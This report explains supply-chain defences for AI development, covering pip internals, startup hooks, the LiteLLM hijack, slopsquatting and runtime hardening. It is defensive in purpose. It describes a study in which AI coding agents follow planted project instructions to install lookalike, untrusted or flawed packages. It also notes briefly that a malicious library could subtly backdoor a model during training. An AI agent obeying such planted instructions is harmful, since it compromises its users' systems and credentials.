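# Hardened machine learning runtimes and third-party library control as supply-chain defences for AI development

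## What a machine learning runtime contains and how outside code enters it

Hardened machine learning runtimes and third-party library control are two defences against software supply-chain attacks, in which an intruder tampers with third-party code that the victim later installs. Teams that build AI models are heavily exposed to these attacks because they write only a small part of the code they run. The rest belongs to the runtime, the complete software environment in which a model trains or answers requests. A hardened runtime is a vetted, slimmed-down version of that environment. Third-party library control is the set of rules and tools that determine which outside packages and versions may enter the runtime, where they may come from, and who must approve them.

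Both names come from the AI Security Framework of Databricks, which sells a platform for data and AI work. The framework lists risks and matches controls to them, and Databricks intends it for teams on other platforms too. Understanding the two controls requires some knowledge of what a runtime contains and how code gets into it.

### From the operating system up to the project code

The lowest layer of a typical training environment consists of operating system files, usually from a Linux distribution, such as the C library that nearly every other program calls, a shell, and the certificates for encrypted connections. Most teams get these files inside an image, a packaged snapshot of a runtime from which they start containers (isolated environments that share the host machine's kernel). The kernel part of the GPU driver belongs to the host, and the container reaches it through device files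 and a small driver library. The next layer is NVIDIA's CUDA libraries, which let programs run general calculations on a GPU. Above them are Python, a framework such as PyTorch (which supplies the arrays, gradients and optimisers), many utility packages for jobs like data loading and logging, and finally the team's own project code.

For example, the release notes for Databricks Runtime 18 LTS ML, a prebuilt environment for machine learning, list seven NVIDIA components for machines with GPUs, including CUDA 12.9, cuDNN (routines for neural networks) and NCCL (communication between GPUs). They also highlight ten updated Python packages, including PyTorch 2.9.0, the model library transformers 4.57.1 and a client for OpenAI's services, before giving the full library lists. The runtime is built on another, Databricks Runtime 18 LTS, which has its own contents. A project that needs only PyTorch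 still gets Keras, XGBoost and LangChain.

The component versions in a prebuilt runtime can also stay unchanged for a while. Microsoft (2026), which offers the same product on its Azure cloud, lists identical versions of all seventeen components for the sibling release 18.2 ML, dated April 2026. This stability keeps out both newly tampered component releases and fixes.

### One installation, step by step

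Most teams add packages to those already in the runtime. They can do this by running `pip install` followed by the package name. pip is the standard installer for Python, and its documentation divides its work into four stages: interpreting the request, resolving dependencies, building packages where necessary, and installing the result.

Besides a package name, pip accepts a web address, a local directory or a file, and it can fetch source code from a Git repository. In these cases pip does not get the package itself from a package index, so a rule about permitted indexes does not cover them.

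When given a plain package name, pip looks in a package index, a server that holds packages for installers to fetch. The default is PyPI, the main public index for Python. Companies with private packages often add their own server as an extra index. pip gives no index priority. It collects candidates from all of them and takes the best match by version number, treating identical versions from different indexes as interchangeable. An outsider who learns the name of a private package can therefore publish a higher version under that name on PyPI and have pip pick it, an attack known as dependency confusion. For this reason, pip's documentation marks the extra-index option as unsafe for private packages.

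pip installs the latest stable version that satisfies the constraints in the request, and it leaves an already installed version alone unless the user asks for an upgrade. A laptop set up months ago therefore keeps its old packages, while a new container or an automated build that starts from nothing can install a release published the same day, unless the team has pinned the versions.

Dependencies complicate this stage because pip starts without a list of what the requested package needs. An overview by pip's developers describes a loop in which pip fetches the index page listing the files for one package name, downloads one of those files, reads its metadata and adds the dependencies it finds to the tree. pip then repeats these steps for each dependency. pip's guide *Dependency Resolution* illustrates the loop with an imaginary package, `tea`, which depends on `hot-water`, `spoon` and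 `cup`. pip takes the newest `tea`, then the newest `spoon`, then the newest `cup`, and finds that this `cup` does not work with this `spoon`. It then tries older versions of `cup`, and in the sample output it downloads eleven versions of that package.

Pip downloads packages as wheels or source distributions. A wheel is an archive that is ready to unpack. A source distribution is an archive of raw source code and a metadata file, and it must be built into a wheel before it can be installed. According to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Package Formats*, pip falls back on the source distribution when it cannot find a wheel to install, for instance because the publisher never made one for that processor or Python version.

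The difference matters for security because building a package means running code that its author chose. pip hands the source distribution to a build backend, a program such as setuptools or hatchling, and the package can include its own build script, traditionally a file named `setup.py`. The backend works in an isolated build environment, but this only keeps its packages separate from the user's. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code*, the backend is still an ordinary Python program that can read the user's files or create new ones. The handbook also cites a count that Christopher Ariza presented at the PyTexas conference in 2026, which found that 454 of the top 1,000 packages on PyPI still ship a `setup.py`. This is only a rough measure of exposure, because many of those packages may also publish wheels, in which case pip normally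 never runs the script, and a package without a `setup.py` can still run code through another backend.

Build code can also run earlier than most users would guess. Some source distributions reveal their dependencies only when pip starts to build them, so pip may have to run a package's code just to learn what else it needs. In a case like the eleven versions of `cup`, pip may therefore run code from a version it later rejects, and the final list of installed packages will not mention that version. The same risk applies when a user tries to inspect a package before installing it. pip has a dry-run option that resolves a request without installing anything, and a command that only downloads, but the Python blogger zahlman warns in *Python packaging* against using either on an untrusted source distribution, because pip will try to build it and may run arbitrary code.

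Once pip has a wheel for every package, it finishes by removing any versions it is replacing and unpacking the new files into `site-packages`, the folder where Python looks for installed packages. It installs dependencies before the packages that need them.

### When package code gets to run

A package's code can thus run during installation, but a team that accepts only wheels avoids the build step. The code can also run at two later points, even if the package was installed from a wheel.

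One way outside code enters the runtime is through import. When a program contains the line `import foo`, Python runs the package's initial file from top to bottom, with all the permissions of the user who started the program. No setting makes this safe. Python also has no permissions for individual packages, so a library that draws progress bars in the same process as the training loop can read the same files, environment variables and access keys.

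Outside code can also run every time Python starts. Python automatically loads a standard module, *site*, which assembles the list of folders where Python looks for code. According to its documentation, *site* reads configuration files ending in `.pth` in `site-packages`. Each line of such a file normally names one more folder to search, but for backward compatibility Python executes any line that begins with `import`. A `.pth` file that uses this feature is a startup hook, and any package can include one.

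A startup hook runs even in programs that never use the package that installed it. Pip is a Python program, so running `pip uninstall` in the affected environment may well trigger the hook of the package being removed. Starting Python with the `-S` option disables startup hooks, but it also disables the ordinary search through `site-packages`, so few real programs could run that way.

In March 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that forwards requests to many language model providers. Both versions were distributed as wheels. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* (2026) reports that version 1.82.7 carried its payload in the module that forwards requests, so the malicious code ran during normal use. Version 1.82.8 added a startup hook that ran even if the package was never imported.

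Python's developers are phasing out `import` lines in `.pth` files. Version 3.15 deprecates them but still executes them in most cases; versions 3.18 and 3.19 will ignore them. Outside code will still be able to run at startup, because 3.15 also introduces `.start` files, which name functions for Python to call each time it starts. These files are easier to inspect because each line must name a function in a package rather than contain code itself. Defenders will need to search for `.start` files as well as `.pth` files.

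### Packages that nobody on the team chose

A person who runs `pip install tea` chooses only `tea`. pip selects the other packages using metadata written by the maintainers of `tea`, `spoon` and `cup`. A dependency is a package that other code needs, and a transitive dependency is a dependency of a dependency. For example, PyTorch depends on SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra, and SymPy depends on mpmath, a library for high-precision arithmetic. Somebody who trains image classifiers has no particular reason to have heard of mpmath, but it is installed in their environment, and its maintainers could put code there.

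Transitive dependencies affect anything a team might do about outside code. Approving packages by name achieves little if people approve only the packages they ask for, since most packages in the finished environment may be ones nobody requested. The dependency tree can also change without any action by the team, because if a maintainer three levels down adds a dependency or publishes a new version, the next fresh installation picks it up, provided the version constraints allow it. Since every package has the same rights once it runs, the least known package in the tree is as good an entry point as the most famous one, and probably a better one because fewer people watch it.

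### The two controls in the Databricks framework

Databricks lists "Use hardened Runtime for Machine Learning" as control DASF 48 and "Third-party library control" as DASF 53. The risk most relevant to the preceding pages is 5.4, "Malicious libraries". Databricks warns that attackers can upload malicious libraries to public repositories and that these can compromise systems, data and models, so administrators should "manage and restrict the installation and usage of third-party libraries". It adds that the risk may also arise during data preparation, when analysts explore a dataset. This is sensible, because people install libraries without much thought during exploratory work.

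Databricks released version 2.0 of the framework in February 2025. In March 2026 it published an extension on AI agents, which brought the total to 97 risks and 73 controls. The extension maps two of the new risks to DASF 53. Both concern the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools.

| Risk | What it describes | DASF 48 | DASF 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 Malicious libraries | Harmful packages in public repositories | No | Yes |
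| 7.3 ML supply chain vulnerabilities | Poisoned models that other people reuse | Yes | Yes |
| 7.4 Source code control attack | Changes to the source of an algorithm or a third-party library | No | Yes |
| 13.21 Supply chain attacks | Compromised MCP servers, malicious dependencies, maintainers who turn on their users | No | Yes |
| 13.35 Update and patch management | Unverified updates and late patches in MCP clients | No | Yes |

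The mapping between controls and risks is imprecise. Databricks lists DASF 48 only for risk 7.3, in which an attacker tampers with a popular image-recognition model in a public collection and everyone who adapts it inherits the damage. A hardened runtime does little against weights that misclassify certain pictures. It would do more against 5.4, and patching, the subject of 13.35, is a large part of what security engineers usually mean by hardening, but DASF 48 is not listed for either. Databricks (2024) described risk 7.4 in version 1.1 of the framework, giving third-party libraries and the random number generator as examples of code that an attacker might alter. Version 2.0 omits that description, going from 7.3 straight to 8.1, although 7.4 is still listed among the risks that DASF 53 addresses.

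DASF 53 is the only control the framework lists for malicious libraries (5.4). Limits on outbound connections appear under 7.3 and 7.4 but not under 5.4, even though stolen credentials have to leave the network. A team that followed the framework exactly would rely entirely on keeping malicious packages out.

Under DASF 53, administrators manage which third-party libraries people may install and use, as the control's title suggests. On the Databricks platform they do this through an allowlist, a list of permitted items. The description of DASF 48 does not match its title. It mentions prebuilt libraries, automatic creation of computing clusters, scaling and cost management, a refined user interface, collaboration features and training resources, but no hardening steps such as removing components, applying patches or restricting changes. It also mentions the integration of custom libraries,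 which is a way for outside code to enter the runtime. The 2026 extension repeats the DASF 48 description unchanged.

Following ordinary security practice, this report defines a hardened runtime as one whose contents somebody has vetted, reduced to what the work needs, patched, and locked against casual change. A vendor's prebuilt runtime may be a good starting point, but it is not hardened just because it is labelled that way.

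A team has to decide which attacks it wants to stop before it can judge any control, and it needs a sound base runtime before rules about additional packages are much use. It then decides which sources packages may come from, which exact versions to allow, and when to update them. Once source and version are settled, the team can sensibly check who built each file, and it has fewer packages to screen for malicious code. Some bad packages will pass all of these checks, so the team also limits what a library can access when it runs. Finally, it tests whether the controls hold and rehearses its response to finding a malicious library.

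## Deciding which attacks to defend against

Outside code can harm an AI development team in seven main ways. In three of them, somebody installs the wrong package: one whose name resembles a popular package's, one whose name an AI coding tool made up, or a public package that shares its name with a private one. In two others, the team requests the right package but receives a malicious version, because an attacker has taken over the package's release process or a tool used to build it. The last two don't require a malicious package. A downloaded model file can run code when a program loads it, and a legitimate library can contain a known flaw that the team has not patched.

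A team has to tell these attacks apart because most controls stop only some of them. For instance, an allowlist of package names blocks a package with a misspelled name but allows a malicious new version of an approved package.

### Installing the wrong package

In the simplest attack, an attacker registers a lookalike of a popular package's name and waits for people to mistype the original. Registration is free, and PyPI does not review first uploads. Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, searched public code in June 2026 and found `tdqm`, a misspelling of the progress-bar library `tqdm`, in more than 960 requirements files (lists of packages for pip to install). They also cite an earlier experiment in which Tschacher counted 45,334 installations of lookalike packages in two weeks across the Python, JavaScript and Ruby package indexes.

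AI coding agents now do much of the typing, since they read a project's instructions and run the installation commands themselves. Bagmar and Saraf planted bad instructions in realistic Python projects and asked agents to set the projects up, without mentioning security. They tested nine combinations of a model and a harness, the program that carries out the model's commands. The agents corrected blatant misspellings such as `tranformers` in nearly every run, but did worse with plausible alternatives, such as `azurecore` for the real `azure-core`. Results also depended on the harness. In one test with an untrusted package server, the same model avoided the trap in all ten runs under one harness but in only 9 of 30 under another, so a team cannot assume that a better model will solve the problem.

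A malicious package does not need a name that imitates a legitimate one. The Hacker News' *8 Malicious PyPI Packages Use Python Dependencies as Keys* (2026) describes a campaign that began in September 2026 and used bland names such as `mailreader` and `webreader`. `mailreader` contained a working mail parser. A check for misspelled names would have missed all eight packages, but an allowlist would have blocked them because nobody had approved them.

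Dependency confusion, in which pip installs a public package instead of a private one with the same name, also works without a misspelling. Birsan demonstrated it in 2021 against Apple, Microsoft and other companies, and an attacker later used a similar method to get a fake version of `torchtriton`, a PyTorch dependency, into standard installations. The defence is to control which index each package may come from. Agents offer little protection, since they installed from untrusted sources almost every time in Bagmar and Saraf's tests.

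### Names that AI tools invent

Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. In an attack called slopsquatting, an attacker registers one of these names and can then infect the computer of the next person who follows the same recommendation.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024; presented at USENIX Security 2025) was the first large measurement of how often models name packages that do not exist. The researchers collected 576,000 code samples by giving 16 models coding tasks in Python and JavaScript. Some tasks came from the question site Stack Overflow, and a model wrote the others from descriptions of popular packages. The name in an `import` line can differ from the package's name, so the researchers collected the installation commands in the output and also asked each model which packages the code or the task required. They then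 checked these names against full lists of the packages on PyPI and npm, the main JavaScript index. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models.

They also took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%. This repetition makes the attack practical, because an attacker can ask a model common questions, note the invented names that recur, and register them.

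The models in that study are now old. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same kinds of prompts to five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek in April 2026, and checked the package names against the live indexes that November. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions were invented, or 4.4% to 6.0% for Python alone. The lowest rate is almost the same as the lowest in 2024, though DeepSeek's open model now does about as well as the commercial ones. These figures may be too low, because the prompts had been public since January 2025 and the models may have trained on them. Coding agents may recommend fewer invented packages than these figures suggest, because they can look a package up first.

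Package hallucination is a bigger problem for teams that run small open models. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that 24.7% of the Python packages named by eight models did not exist. Retrieval, which adds relevant reference material to the prompt, reduced this to 11.5%.

Attackers have so far made little use of the package names that models invent. Of the 2,282 invented names that Churilov tracked, 25 were registered within about six months. One carried malware, one was an empty placeholder and one was an empty package. Churilov did not inspect the other 22. Researchers and defenders also reserve such names, so a registration does not prove an attack. The models also suggested at least 23 other names that had belonged to malicious packages, which the indexes have since removed. The 104 names that all five models invented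 are probably the most attractive targets, because a single registration could catch users of several providers. However, the indexes block outsiders from registering some of these names.

A tool that only checks whether a package exists does not stop this attack, because the attacker's package does exist. An allowlist stops it for the same reason it stops lookalikes.

### How attackers hijacked LiteLLM

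A hijacked release is a malicious version of a genuine package, published by someone who has taken over the package's account or release process. The best documented case in AI development is the LiteLLM compromise of March 2026, which began with another of the seven attacks, a compromised build tool.

Trivy is an open-source security scanner that many projects run automatically whenever they build their software. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, a group called TeamPCP tampered with it on March 19 by taking control of a repository from which projects fetch Trivy and changing existing version tags to point to a malicious release.

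LiteLLM's build pipeline ran Trivy without specifying an exact version, so it picked up the malicious one. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, name two further mistakes in *Security Townhall Updates*. All steps of the pipeline shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived credentials for publishing releases. Trivy, a scanner that had no need to publish anything, could therefore read the token for LiteLLM's PyPI account, and the malicious version sent it to the attackers. Snyk places the theft on the build service GitHub Actions, but Dholakia and Jaff, who are in a better position to know, say that everything ran on a rival service, CircleCI.

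On March 24, the attackers used the token to upload LiteLLM 1.82.7 straight to PyPI at 10:39 UTC, and 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. They did not alter LiteLLM's main source code, so anyone who reviewed it on GitHub would have found nothing wrong.

In version 1.82.7, the attackers hid the malware in the forwarding module, `proxy_server.py`. Version 1.82.8 kept that code and added the startup hook, `litellm_init.pth`, so the malware ran whenever Python started.

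Once running, the malware gathered passwords and keys from environment variables, configuration files and command histories. It looked for SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, encrypted what it found, and sent it to `models.litellm.cloud`, an address the attackers had registered the day before. It also installed a background service that checked another server for new instructions every five minutes. On a Kubernetes cluster (a group of machines managed together to run containers), it tried to read all stored secrets and spread to every machine.

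A mistake in the attackers' startup hook exposed the attack. Callum McMahon, who works at the AI research company FutureSearch, was testing a code editor plugin that had pulled in LiteLLM as a transitive dependency. The hook launched a new copy of Python, which triggered the hook again, and this repeated until his computer ran out of memory. McMahon posted a warning on LiteLLM's GitHub page at 11:48 UTC. About an hour later, the attackers buried it under 88 automated comments in 102 seconds and used a maintainer's stolen account to close the discussion.

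Checking the files against PyPI's hashes would not have exposed the malware. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if a file changes, and Snyk points out that the files matched because the attackers had uploaded them through the genuine account. A lock file, which records the exact version and hash of every package, did protect teams that had made one before March 24 and had not updated it since. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that users of its official container image were also safe, because that image installs fixed versions.

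### How many installations the attack reached

PyPI's *Incident Report* counts more than 119,000 downloads of the two malicious versions. The first user report arrived 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. PyPI quarantined the package 2 hours 32 minutes after the upload, which made it impossible to install.

LiteLLM gives a much shorter exposure of about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch gives 46. These figures are hard to reconcile with PyPI's timeline, in which nobody had reported the package that soon. PyPI's figure deserves more trust because PyPI imposed the quarantine, and Snyk's estimate of about three hours is fairly close. LiteLLM also advises anyone who installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check whether they are affected, and that window is the safer one to use.

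The choice of time window also explains most of a disagreement about the number of downloads. Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, reports that Daniel Hnyk counted 46,996 downloads using PyPI's public data, but only for the 46 minutes. That is about 1,020 downloads a minute, compared with an average of 783 over PyPI's longer period.

PyPI concludes that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations were fetching the latest version. The calculation is easy to check:

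- In a normal week people install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times. A week has 10,080 minutes, so this is 1,488 to 1,984 installations a minute.
- The malicious versions had 119,000 downloads in 152 minutes, or 783 a minute.
- Dividing 783 by the two normal rates gives a share of 39 to 53%.

PyPI's range is therefore at least roughly right. Snyk puts normal traffic higher, at 3.4 million downloads a day, which would lower the share to about a third. Traffic also varies by hour, and downloads can outnumber victims because an automated build may install the same package hundreds of times a day. Even a share of a third would mean that a very large number of systems accept new code from LiteLLM's publisher within minutes, before anyone has looked at it.

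Many of those systems belonged to people who had never chosen to install LiteLLM. FutureSearch's *Have you been pwned?* found 2,337 packages that depended on it directly. Of these, 88% allowed the malicious versions, and the other 283 had version limits that excluded them. A library's developers could be protected by their own lock file while people who newly installed the library received the malware, because a published package does not include its lock file.

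TeamPCP's theft of credentials through Trivy also led to malicious versions of `telnyx`, the Python client for a communications service. PyPI received the first report 1 hour 45 minutes after the upload and quarantined the package 3 hours 42 minutes after the upload. Its automatic quarantine system, which gives extra weight to reports from trusted people, did this without an administrator. This still took longer than the manual response to LiteLLM, perhaps because LiteLLM had far more users who could report the problem (PyPI received 13 reports about it).

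Lock files and cooldowns directly address hijacked releases. A cooldown refuses versions published less than a set time ago, and a cooldown of one day would have blocked the malicious versions of both packages. To defend against compromised build tools, a team should also fix the version of each tool in its pipeline and keep credentials away from steps that do not need them. A similar attack came before Trivy, in 2024, when an attacker abused the automated release process of Ultralytics, a popular AI library, to publish versions that mined cryptocurrency. Bagmar and Saraf note that the attack came in through a proposed change labelled as documentation.

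### Model files and known flaws

Many model files use pickle, a Python format for saving objects. A pickle file can contain instructions that Python carries out while loading it, so opening a model from a stranger can run that stranger's code. The `mailreader` package from the 2026 campaign hid its malware in a pickle file disguised as a configuration file. That file was not a model, but a malicious model file works in the same way. Package rules do not protect against malicious models that people download separately. A team also needs to prefer model formats that store only numbers, and to scan or isolate files in other formats.

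Known flaws are mistakes by a library's developers, so attackers can exploit them without tampering with the library. The public notice that prompts users to update also shows attackers where to look. Ordinary project instructions can bring back old versions. Bagmar and Saraf wrote instructions that asked for package versions with published flaws, and most agents installed them without objection. In one comparison, telling the agent to check versions raised detection from two runs in ten to all ten. The main defence is to patch the runtime and its packages regularly and remove unused components. However, waiting before updating, which helps defend against hijacked releases, also delays security fixes.

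### What attackers want from AI developers

The confirmed losses from package attacks are mostly credentials, which are small, easy to find automatically and quick to sell or use. AI companies' access keys for language models and for cloud accounts with GPUs are unusually valuable. Arghire (2026), in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, reports that hackers have been stealing AI access tokens for "LLM-jacking", in which criminals use the models and leave the victim with the bill. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, describes a second LiteLLM compromise in October 2026, in which an attacker was already testing stolen Amazon keys for access to AI models about four and a half hours after the malicious upload.

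Credentials can also give an attacker access to everything else. Model weights, the numbers a model has learned, may fill hundreds of gigabytes and would be slow to smuggle out through a malicious package. A key to the storage account that holds them is a short line of text, so the package can send it out quickly and the attacker can use it later from another machine.

Three AI companies confirmed that they were victims of package attacks between March and May 2026:

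Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, was the first organisation to acknowledge a breach through TeamPCP's campaign, according to SANS Internet Storm Center (2026). The company said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The extortion group Lapsus$ claims to have taken up to four terabytes, including source code and database records, but Mercor has not confirmed this. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* reports that Meta suspended its projects with the company and that OpenAI was investigating whether its training data had leaked. Training methods may also have leaked, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

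OpenAI lost a limited number of credentials in May when a self-spreading attack on JavaScript packages reached two employees' devices. *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the affected code repositories also held the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its applications, so the company replaced them. It found no evidence that the attackers had taken intellectual property or altered its software.

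**Mistral**, a French AI company, was hit by the same attack through a developer's device. The attackers published a malicious version of its Python client, 2.4.6, which stole credentials on Linux machines when a program imported it (Mistral, 2026). TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that TeamPCP then offered five gigabytes of code for sale, allegedly including training and fine-tuning code. Mistral confirmed that the intruders had reached a code management system, but said the data did not come from its core repositories and its research environments were untouched.

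Attackers have stolen training data in practice, though nobody has attributed the clearest case to a package. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that intruders took datasets and "other AI-related data" from Fireworks, which runs models for other companies. In the second of two breaches, they came in through a cloud provider and ran their own workload on Fireworks' development machines.

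None of these four companies has reported a tampered training run or specifically confirmed the loss of model weights. A malicious library could cause either, because code in the same process as the training loop can change examples before the model learns from them, adjust the weights directly, or copy each saved version. A crude change would probably show up as poor results, but a subtle one could give the model a hidden behaviour without affecting its test scores. The lack of reported cases is therefore weaker evidence that none occurred than it would be for credential theft, which tends to be discovered when somebody uses the stolen credentials. It still makes sense to treat credential theft as the expected outcome of a malicious package, and tampering as a rarer outcome that matters most to teams whose models many people will rely on.

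### Matching attacks to controls

For each attack, the table lists the most effective control, a second control in case the first fails, and a measure that may look sufficient but is not. Egress control limits which outside addresses a program may contact.

| Attack | Main control | Second control | Not enough by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalike name | Allowlist of packages | Screening of new packages | Hash checks, since the wrong package has a valid hash |
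| Invented name | Allowlist of packages | Screening of new packages | Checking that the package exists |
| Dependency confusion | One controlled index | Lock file with hashes | Allowlist of names without sources |
| Hijacked release | Lock file and cooldown | Egress control | Approval of the package by name |
| Compromised build tool | Fixed tool versions, credentials only where needed | Short-lived publishing credentials | Locking only the application's packages |
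| Malicious model file | Formats that hold only data | Scanning and isolation | Any rule that covers only packages |
| Known flaw | Regular patching | Removal of unused components | Lock file that nobody updates |

Few teams can introduce all of these defences at once. To decide on an order, a team can consider how often its own habits expose it to each attack and what the malicious code could reach if it ran.

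Suppose twenty people fine-tune open models on rented GPUs. They rebuild their container every night with the newest packages, they have no private packages, and their training jobs have a key to the team's cloud storage. If attackers hijack a package in that container for 152 minutes, as happened with LiteLLM, a nightly build at a random time has about an 11% chance of installing the hijacked version (152 of the day's 1,440 minutes), and an hourly build is certain to install it. If each person also installs the package afresh once a week at a random time, there is about a 26% chance that at least one of them installs the hijacked version.

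The risk from invented names looks much smaller. Around 5% of the Python packages a model suggests do not exist, and on Churilov's figures someone registers about 1% of those names within six months. Roughly one suggestion in 2,000 would then lead to a newly registered package, and most such packages may be harmless. An attacker who concentrated on the most common invented names could raise that figure greatly, but for now this team should deal with hijacked releases first, not least because a lock file and a cooldown take little effort. Model files could come second if people often try out models from unknown publishers, since those files would run beside the same storage key. Dependency confusion comes last because the team has no private package names to imitate.

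A company that serves a model to the public would rank the attacks differently. If it already installs from lock files, it is protected from most hijacked releases, but its server accepts requests from anyone on the internet, so a known flaw in the serving software would be its first priority. Dependency confusion may come next if the company uses private packages and its developers still add PyPI as an extra index.

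## Choosing, hardening and patching the base runtime

A team can get its base runtime from a cloud platform, the GPU maker or a company that sells hardened images, or build its own. Whoever supplies the runtime chooses the operating system files, GPU libraries and Python packages beneath the team's code, and has to patch them when someone finds a flaw.

### Four kinds of supplier

A cloud platform's runtime takes the least work. Databricks (2026) released Runtime 19 for Machine Learning in June with more than 250 Python packages, all listed by version in the release notes. It removed about 40 machine learning packages that were in Runtime 18 ML, including TensorFlow and Keras. A smaller runtime is easier to patch, but a team that still needs TensorFlow now has to install it and keep it up to date.

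Databricks patches its runtimes often, but mostly below the Python layer. Microsoft's *Databricks Runtime maintenance updates* lists twelve updates to Runtime 18 LTS, the base of the ML version, between June 29 and November 10, 2026, or about one every 12 days. Ten included operating system security fixes. Only two changed any Python libraries, and none of the four libraries changed was a framework. Databricks updates some components much more slowly. Runtime 17.3 LTS did not receive a December 2024 version of the web server library Jetty until September 2026. A running cluster gets none of these fixes until somebody restarts it, so Databricks' *Best practices for security, compliance, and privacy* recommends restarting clusters on a regular schedule.

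NVIDIA publishes a PyTorch image every month. According to NVIDIA's *PyTorch Release 26.04*, the April 2026 edition contains CUDA, tools for speeding up models, a data-loading library and JupyterLab, a browser-based notebook editor. JupyterLab is useful for research, but on a production server it is another web application to patch. Paying customers can choose versions that change less often. NVIDIA's *Securing the AI Software Stack* describes a production branch that keeps one version stable for nine months while it receives security updates. Support ends after that period, and the October 2025 branch reached its end of life in July 2026, according to NVIDIA's *Production Branch*.

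According to NVIDIA's *Vulnerability Response*, the company does not publish images with known flaws rated critical or high, except in cases such as when no fix exists yet. It explains these exceptions in a VEX document, a machine-readable statement of whether a flaw affects a particular product. Which flaws the rule covers depends on the source of the rating. NVIDIA uses GitHub's ratings for Python packages, the Linux distribution's for operating system packages, and the US National Vulnerability Database's for everything else. It supplies the SBOM (the machine-readable list of components), VEX and signing reports as part of its paid licence.

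Sellers of hardened images compete on how little software their images contain and how quickly they rebuild them. Chainguard rebuilds its images every night, and most of them lack a shell and a package manager. It publishes an advisory for each flaw in each package, stating whether it has fixed the flaw or considers it irrelevant. It offers a free PyTorch starter image, but customers who need a particular version have to contact the company. Smaller suppliers can change hands. For example, Echo is acquiring Minimus, one of Chainguard's competitors.

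A team that builds its own image can patch as quickly as it can rebuild and test. But it should be careful about copying a vendor's package list, because Databricks warns that reproducing the list for Runtime 19 ML can install outdated bundles of the certificates that secure web connections.

| Supplier | Who selects the packages | Patching | Evidence | What the user must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
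| Cloud platform (Databricks) | The platform | About every two weeks, mostly operating system fixes | Package lists by version | The platform's build process, ageing Python packages |
| GPU maker (NVIDIA) | NVIDIA | New image monthly; paid branches monthly or quarterly | Signature; SBOM and VEX with a licence | Closed GPU libraries, pre-release framework code |
| Hardened image (Chainguard) | The seller, who keeps them few | Nightly rebuilds | SBOM, build record, advisories | The seller's build system and its verdicts on flaws |
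| Own image | The team | Whenever the team rebuilds | Whatever the team records | The Linux distribution, PyPI publishers, NVIDIA |

Researchers who try a lot of unfamiliar code will probably be better off with the platform's or NVIDIA's image, because they would spend much of their time adding missing tools to a minimal one. A public model server is better suited to a minimal image, because the server runs one program and strangers can send it requests designed to exploit known flaws.

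### Hardening, step by step

Hardening usually starts with removing shells, compilers and unused packages. In *Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable*, Zhang, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) measured how much of an ML image a job uses. They ran a training, fine-tuning or serving job in each of 15 TensorFlow and PyTorch containers, logged which files the job opened, and deleted the rest. Thirteen of the images shrank by more than half. They then reran three of the jobs, including a 13-day training run, and all performed as before. The method is risky if the test run is too narrow, because a job that later does something new, such as resuming after a crash, may need a deleted file. Another slimming tool they tried, DockerSlim, removed GPU libraries that the containers needed.

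Removing code eliminates its known flaws and leaves fewer tools for an intruder who breaks in through the server. It does little against a malicious Python package, which can already use Python to read files, open network connections and start other programs. Removing the compiler can also break legitimate work, since some PyTorch features compile code while the program runs. The notes for NVIDIA's image include an example that builds a C++ memory allocator this way.

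The next step is to run containers without administrator rights. A container's processes run as root, the administrator account, unless the image or the person starting it sets another user. *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images* (Kapelinski, Machado and Kreutz, 2026) reports that 79.1% of 52,895 widely used images set no dedicated user. Code running as an ordinary user cannot overwrite system files and is less able to exploit flaws in the host's kernel. However, a malicious library runs as the same user as the training job, so it can still read the job's data and storage keys.

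With a read-only file system, code in the container cannot change installed packages, plant a startup hook or install a background service as the LiteLLM malware did. The code can still read keys and send them out. Training jobs need somewhere to write checkpoints and temporary files, and malware can write there too.

Some suppliers also rebuild packages from source instead of copying the files that publishers upload. This would have kept out both malicious versions of LiteLLM, because their malware was never in the project's main source code. Rebuilding does not remove ordinary bugs or help if the attacker changes the source itself. Outsiders also cannot rebuild the whole runtime because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, some GPU packages are not open source.

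Teams should also refer to an image by its digest, a hash of its contents, instead of its tag. The publisher can move a tag such as `latest` to a different image at any time. The attack on the Trivy scanner relied on movable tags in a code repository, and image tags carry the same risk. A digest prevents this kind of swap, but it does not guarantee that the chosen image was safe to begin with. A team that uses a digest also stays on the same image and misses later fixes. Chainguard shows this with one of its own Java images from October 2024, in which a scanner now finds flaws that newer builds have fixed. Teams that use digests therefore need a tool or routine for updating them.

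Finally, the builder attaches an SBOM and a signature. An SBOM names each component and its version, often with its licence and supplier. When news of the LiteLLM attack broke, a team with SBOMs for all its images could have searched them for the two malicious versions. A signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed the image and that it has not changed since. Neither blocks a malicious package. An SBOM would list LiteLLM 1.82.8 like any other component, and the builder would still sign the image.

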